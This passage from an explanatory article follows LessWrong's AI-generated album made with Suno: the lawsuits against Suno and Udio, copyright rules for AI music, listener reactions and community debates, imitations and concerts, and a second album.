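Udio, a rival service, launched in April 2024, too late for the album. A reader thought it might have been easier to use, partly because it could extend a song backwards and so replace a bad beginning. One of the makers tried it for about half an hour and could not get even the start of a usable song. The maker found the sound cleaner than Suno's, but Udio garbled the lyrics much more and was worse at fitting music around them. The maker said these might have been unlucky samples, and half an hour is a short trial compared with the five to ten hours spent on each Suno song. Still, garbled lyrics would matter a lot for this album, because the words are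 most of the point.

People chose the texts, shortened them, described the music they wanted and threw away nearly all of the results. The AI program wrote the tunes, arranged them and sang.

### Rights

While Spotify was still reviewing the album, a reader asked whether there were any significant licensing issues. "No huge licensing issues, I think," one of the makers answered. The team also told another reader who wanted the songs on Spotify that they were free to upload them.

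A more suspicious reader, who produces instrumental music as a hobby and was unhappy to see a program take it over, wondered whether AI art might be just a "repackaging of copyrighted fragments". The reader did not point to a copied passage in any of the fifteen songs. Whoever wrote the prompt that mentions "Das Model" wanted a track to resemble a particular recording, but copyright does not protect a style, and the resulting track may not be on the album.

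In June 2024, less than three months after the album came out, the large record companies Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio for copying their recordings to train AI models. Suno does not deny having used audio from YouTube. According to Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026), Suno argues that this was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, because the copying happened out of public view and led to a new product that infringes nothing. Universal and Sony dispute this, and also say that Suno bypassed YouTube's technical protections to get the audio, which would be unlawful in itself and might weaken the fair use defence.

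Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, but Universal and Sony are still suing. Their original case covers 560 recordings and could cost Suno up to $84 million, by Complete Music Update's calculation. When the judge refused to let them add about 60,000 more, they filed a second suit on 18 September 2026 over 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). They also claim that Suno found an indirect way to train version 6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026).

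On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the second case until it rules on fair use in the first. The motions that could decide the first case aren't due until 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

Udio has settled with Universal and Warner but not with Sony, which filed a second suit of its own on 20 July 2026 over 30,117 recordings, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. To settle with Universal, Udio essentially agreed to replace its general music generator with a service for remixing songs by artists who opt in. Users of that service can't download and release what they make, so Lightcone could not have put an album on Spotify under those terms.

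The Munich Regional Court moved faster than the American courts, ruling against Suno on 31 July 2026 in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) called the ruling a landmark. *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, notes that both sides agreed that Suno had trained its model on the six well-known songs at issue. The ruling makes the hobbyist's suspicion look more plausible. But neither the German case nor the American ones concern Lightcone's songs, and a finding that Suno trained its models unlawfully would not show that any track on the album contains a copied fragment.

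Lightcone probably owns very little of the music under American law. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. It compared revising a prompt and trying again to re-rolling dice, so making 200 attempts per song probably would not count as authorship. In 2023 the Office had already refused to register an AI-generated picture whose maker reported using at least 624 prompts. A federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that copyright requires a human author, but the picture in that case was credited to a machine alone, so the judges did not have to decide how much human help would be enough.

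The Office does accept that people keep the rights to words they wrote, even when the vocals are AI-generated, and that a creative selection and arrangement of AI material can qualify for protection. Lightcone may therefore have a claim to the album as a collection and to the shanty's "yo ho"s. Most of the other words belong to the featured authors or their heirs. Ginsberg's "Howl", for example, is still in copyright, and anyone who releases a version with human or AI vocals normally needs permission. The maker who saw no huge licensing issues did not mention the lyrics.

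## How listeners responded and what came after

LessWrong's users liked the album a great deal. In a June 2026 listing on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, the album's post had 590 karma. Karma is the sum of readers' votes, some of which count for more than others. The post ranked second among all posts from 2024, behind Lightcone's fundraising appeal, which had 612. Habryka posted all of the top three.

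The score is a poor guide to what people thought of the music, because readers could also vote for the joke, the new player or the team that runs the site. A banner on the front page invited visitors to listen. The 185 comments are mixed too, and many report bugs or ask for downloads. One reader in Britain, who had set aside Easter Monday morning for a series of essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, wrote "now I'm angry, not relaxed" because they could not remove the player from the bottom of their Kindle screen.

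One listener noticed that each of the fifteen songs had at least a thousand views on YouTube after nine days. That is at least 15,000 views in total, which a thousand people could produce by playing the album through once. One of the makers added that daily listens were still at 70 per cent of their peak. The maker guessed that people had saved the songs and kept playing them, and saw less sign that streaming services were recommending the album to new listeners.

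### The annual review

Every winter, LessWrong's users re-evaluate posts from the previous calendar year to find out which still seem valuable after the initial hype has faded. LessWrong compares this process to peer review.

The process takes about two months. In the first two weeks users nominate posts, and a post needs two positive votes to continue. A month of written reviews follows, and a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote. Voters then rate how important each post was as an intellectual contribution. Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses ten and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter can give the strongest rating to only eleven posts. Karma votes use no points, and most people cast them while a post is new.

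The review of 2024 posts opened on 1 December 2025, and the results came out on 7 February 2026. Users had nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts, and 196 of those got at least one review and a positive total. An automatic comment under the album had linked to a prediction market on whether it would make the top fifty. The album received no reviews and did not make the top fifty.

RobertM, a member of the LessWrong team, opened the review by asking in its announcement, *Are we full of bullshit?* One commenter wanted an "anti-review" to identify posts that had been widely loved but turned out to be false or confused. Another replied that anyone could make such a list by comparing the karma ranking with the review's results. The album would be near the top of that list, which seems unfair because the review is about intellectual contributions and the album mostly set other people's to music.

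None of the three highest-scoring posts of 2024 has a review, so the lack of reviews doesn't show that opinion had turned against the album. People didn't ignore it just because it was a joke, since Open Asteroid Impact, a spoof company launched on the same day, got three reviews with far less karma. The rules also discourage critics because, as another commenter pointed out, a hostile review of an unreviewed post helps that post into the final vote.

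The repost of Yudkowsky's tweets that supplied the text for "Thought that Faster" did win a place among LessWrong's best posts of 2024. Carlsmith took six of the fifty places, including first, all with essays from the series that the reader with the Kindle had been trying to read.

### Praise, mostly from inside

One listener who had never heard rationalist music before cried at several of the songs and saw in them a way for AI to make good art for very small audiences. Another reader recommended an album that people had made for the midwinter gatherings. The first listener bought it, but was "far more moved" by hearing favourite rationalist writing set to music. Rationalists, including Scott Alexander, had been writing songs for years, so the novelty was hearing essays they already loved as songs.

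A few listeners said that a song had taught them something. One had never really understood "More Dakka" until hearing it sung. Another, a littoral wizard, felt foolish for not having realised that "Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco" came from a longer blog post. The song drew this listener's attention to its source, though they were already on LessWrong.

One commenter hoped that music could bring rationalist ideas to a wider public. They had discovered the philosopher Alan Watts, and become interested in him, after Spotify recommended some quiet hip-hop tracks with clips of him talking. They thought speech over a soft beat would be easier to follow than singing. The idea is reasonable, but the album's makers saw little sign of strangers finding the songs, some of which are hard for newcomers to understand. One listener found the lines about the car and the number in "Prime Factorization"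 jarring. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo loved them but guessed that they made sense only to people who had read the story.

A web search found no press coverage of the album and no outside reviews. Alexander's *Links For April 2024* (2024), a monthly collection for the blog's readers, was probably the most widely read mention. It embedded two songs: "AGI and the EMH" and one of the three that feature Alexander.

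Nearly everyone who commented already shared the album's vocabulary. The closest thing to an outsider's criticism came from someone who registered on LessWrong to object to the lyrics. They liked the music and the friendly monster covered with eyes, but wrote that "optimization" was a dirty word where they lived because it brought to mind managers who sell the factory and lease it back for the sake of one good quarter. They thought a song about rationalism should be like a song about a butterfly.

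### What happens to human musicians

The hobbyist who had wondered about copied fragments, who posts as "the gears to ascension", did not claim that Lightcone had taken work from anybody. They would have had no time to make the backing tracks themselves, and would have said no if asked. But they thought that they and many others in the community could have made better music with more time. In their view, they lacked that time because the world needed saving from AI systems that might take over all of human life, as the music generator was taking over their hobby.

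They also said that AI looks like the sensible choice when a budget is too small to commission a person, but that perhaps the budget should be bigger. They were much more bothered by handing the artistic decisions to a program than by working closely with one. One reader replied that they had taken the original joke to be about much the same concerns.

Another reader expected music to end up like baking: supermarkets sell perfectly good cakes, but people still bake at home because they enjoy sharing something one of them made. This reader never expected to meet the Beatles, so the same notes from a computer would affect them in the same way, but they would certainly not automate a song their wife had written and played on the piano. Rana Dexsin added that recordings had already pushed home and local performance into a niche. Dexsin also mentioned Hatsune Miku, a synthetic singer with a large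 following, and half remembered a song about a producer whose listeners credited the music to the singer and forgot who had written it.

The baking comparison is decent comfort for a hobbyist, since nobody can stop the gears to ascension from playing music. It offers less to people who earn their living selling music to strangers, because this reader was happy to get recordings from a computer instead of a stranger.

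Shankar Sivarajan took a harder line. If a painting was beautiful, Sivarajan did not care whether the artist was ugly or blind, and welcomed machines that could make beauty almost for free. Another commenter, the gears to ascension, asked whether this meant the past had no artistic value. Sivarajan answered that it did have value, but that the burning of the Library of Alexandria would have been just as great a loss if its books had been printed instead of copied by hand. Sivarajan also resented the people who write novels, make films and translate manga, feeling that they despised Sivarajan and everything Sivarajan valued, and welcomed anything that reduced their status.

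The argument got worse, moving on to permanent heroin and tortured clones, until the moderators restricted how often either of them could post. Sivarajan called this kind of abuse of power an atrocity. A day later, the gears to ascension apologised for jumping to conclusions and suspected that the two of them did not want very different things.

Sivarajan may really be indifferent to who made the album, but some of its first listeners did care, and they disagreed about whether AI authorship counted for or against it. One, as mentioned earlier, expected to listen less if the music came from an AI. Another had thought the voices and beats were a little bland, about right for an amateur band, and was delighted to learn that there was no band. This listener later decided that only the first song or two had been bland.

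### The song about the dead

"Dath Ilan's Song", the toast to everyone who has died, caused a quieter disagreement. A listener who admired most of the album called it "pretty unhealthy". In the lyrics, our sins can never be undone and no single death will be forgiven. The listener thought almost any talk of a sin nobody can remove should count as "a powerful psychological attack". They also objected to the word "our" because it makes people responsible for things they haven't done. They asked rationalists to imagine a song in which the descendants of Westerners still feel guilty about slavery millions of years from now. They thought the same mechanism had done a lot of damage to left-wing politics.

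The person who had asked for these reasons half agreed. They had already suspected that the line about forgiveness was mildly unhealthy, since they believed that people should in some sense forgive most horrible things. But they wanted *some* way to mourn that matched the size of the loss without growing into the kind of attack the critic described. They also thought it reasonable to be wary of a pop version, because it would reach listeners who didn't know the background. Until then, people had mostly discussed the song rarely and in private, with others who did.

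Drake Morrison heard the song and immediately wanted it played at their funeral. They drew strength and comfort from it, and doubted it would work without the words about sins and forgiveness. Morrison said their friends found them a bit odd for thinking about death and loss so much.

Someone else wrote a second verse in reply. Its singer is bitter after hearing the song, then realises that they will not be there when the last sun goes out. They decide to relax with their friends and leave them the hard work.

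The critic is right that the words, taken literally, accuse everybody and offer no way to make amends. But the lyric doesn't make clear who is refusing to forgive. If the survivors are refusing to excuse death itself, the line is closer to defiance than to guilt, and Morrison's comfort is easier to understand. Someone who finds the song on Spotify gets no help in choosing between these readings.

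### Imitators and concerts

Several readers began making their own songs within days. One thought "Nihil Supernum" should be a Gregorian chant, since it was already in Latin. Another promptly announced that the "Fooming Shaggoths" had recorded one, which was the first take and took about five minutes to make. Kokotajlo tried the same text in other styles and liked synth metal best.

The most ambitious imitation came from the Qualia Research Institute, a small organisation that studies consciousness. The institute's *The Musical Album of 2024* (2024) opens with praise for the LessWrong album. The writer got goosebumps from "Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco" and found it deeply satisfying to hear "extremely nerdy intellectual content" sung well. During a trip to Berlin, the writer and three others wrote lyrics about the institute's research and turned them into songs with Suno and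 other tools. They picked the best of a great many attempts and admitted that even these needed more work.

The institute's songs put theories into rhyme. One is about the geometry of DMT experiences, another is about editing predators' genes to stop them causing suffering, and a third sets the institute's 2022 annual report to music, including its million views and community meetups. The lyrics appear in order of educational value. Lightcone mostly started from texts that people already enjoyed reading, and the difference is noticeable. The institute's liveliest lyrics are those of the bonus track, about a shopkeeper downstairs who sells vapes and almond milk and turns out to believe that consciousness is everywhere.

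The Fooming Shoggoths gave concerts at LessOnline, a festival for bloggers and their readers that Lightcone holds at Lighthaven. A recording of the 2024 concert went up on YouTube. One listener, AmandaFromBethlehem, used to open the whole video and skip to one song because it was not available anywhere else.

The 2025 festival had a 24-song Suno playlist, *LessOnline 2025*. Its style prompts include a Soviet-era synth anthem with "martial rhythms" and an unaccompanied sea shanty, and one track lasts seven seconds. The prompt for the pirate version of the Tarski litany reappears, as does the German industrial track, still 2:59 long. The German track's inclusion makes it somewhat more likely that its prompt was the one used for "Answer to Job", since a discarded take would be an odd choice for a festival.

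A listener who wanted the new songs on an ordinary music service asked on LessWrong, *When will the Fooming Shoggoths songs from LessOnline 2025 come out?* One of the makers answered that a day or two of work remained, mostly polishing and packaging, plus roughly one remaster and one new song. The maker said the release could come any week or take a few months.

### The second album

*You Have Not Been a Good User* was out by early May 2026. It has thirteen songs, nine of which the team had finished about a year earlier. One team member wrote eleven of the songs. Ben Pace, another member, wrote "Dance Of the Doomsday Clock", and Raemon wrote the title song.

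The title song sets to music the quarrel between Bing and its user, which several listeners had wanted on the first album. One of them, James Payor, had posted his own version in the comments in 2024. Raemon's song was apparently circulating that year too, because one fan reported having been obsessed with it since then. A listener noticed that the singer sometimes sings "good chatbot" where the published lyrics have "good Bing"; the real bot had used both phrases.

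The first album set existing writing to music, while the second has almost entirely new words "with no obvious source material". The maker who wrote most of them wanted songs about things they cared about, or wanted to make fun of, that would also be "decently good on their own, just as songs". They did not think they had matched their favourite artists, but they did think the songs were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that nobody else's music was better in subject or quality without being worse in the other. This claim is more modest than it sounds, because few other musicians write about the same concerns.

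The worries are mostly about the end of the world. In "Friday's Far Enough For Milk", a shopper wonders whether it is still worth checking when the milk will go off, and decides that they probably have until Friday. The song applies the same thought to a relationship. "I Knew the Name" is about someone who saw the danger from AI long before other people did, tried everything to stop it, and found that being right early didn't help. The maker explained both songs in the comments when listeners were puzzled. Like the songs on the first album, these are for people who already believe AI is dangerous and have to carry on with daily life, and they don't try to persuade anyone else.

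Some listeners responded strongly. AmandaFromBethlehem cried at the song about the milk and went to hug her husband. One listener, who had expected AI doom since 2003, heard their own experience in "I Knew the Name". Another, who works on AI safety, had spent the past year playing "Machines of Loving Grace" or "Station 4" whenever their motivation ran out. "Friendly Fire" reminded this listener of people they had met at Anthropic, who joked that they had been depressed and so were working extra hard to bring about the end of the world. The listener knew the jokes were a way of coping but was still hurt by them.

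Opinions of the music were less consistent. One listener classed ten songs as soft indie hipster music and an eleventh as indie hipster rock, could not stand the genre, and wanted more variety. Another thought there was too much variety, since every song had a new singer and style and only the lyrics held the album together. A third, whose spoken English was not good enough to follow the words, had disliked nearly every earlier track but quickly came to like the new ones, so for that listener, at least, the maker had succeeded in writing songs that worked just as songs.

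Lightcone released a remastered version of the first album at the same time. The performances themselves seem to have changed, whereas remastering normally means adjusting the sound of an existing recording. One listener, who found some tracks worse, compared them to a concert by a musician who has played a song too often and starts to vary it. Where the original ended on a plain final note, the new version might stop just below that note and then slide up to it.

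AmandaFromBethlehem noticed something similar in "Machines of Loving Grace", which she knew from an earlier version. She thought the guitar sounded much better, but that the harmonies on two phrases were gone. She suspected the cause was Suno's feature for remaking a song with its latest model, and worried that repeated use would degrade the songs, as happens to an image when an AI image generator repeatedly copies its own output. After a few more listens, she found the harmonies were still there but very faint, and asked whether sound editing software could make them louder.
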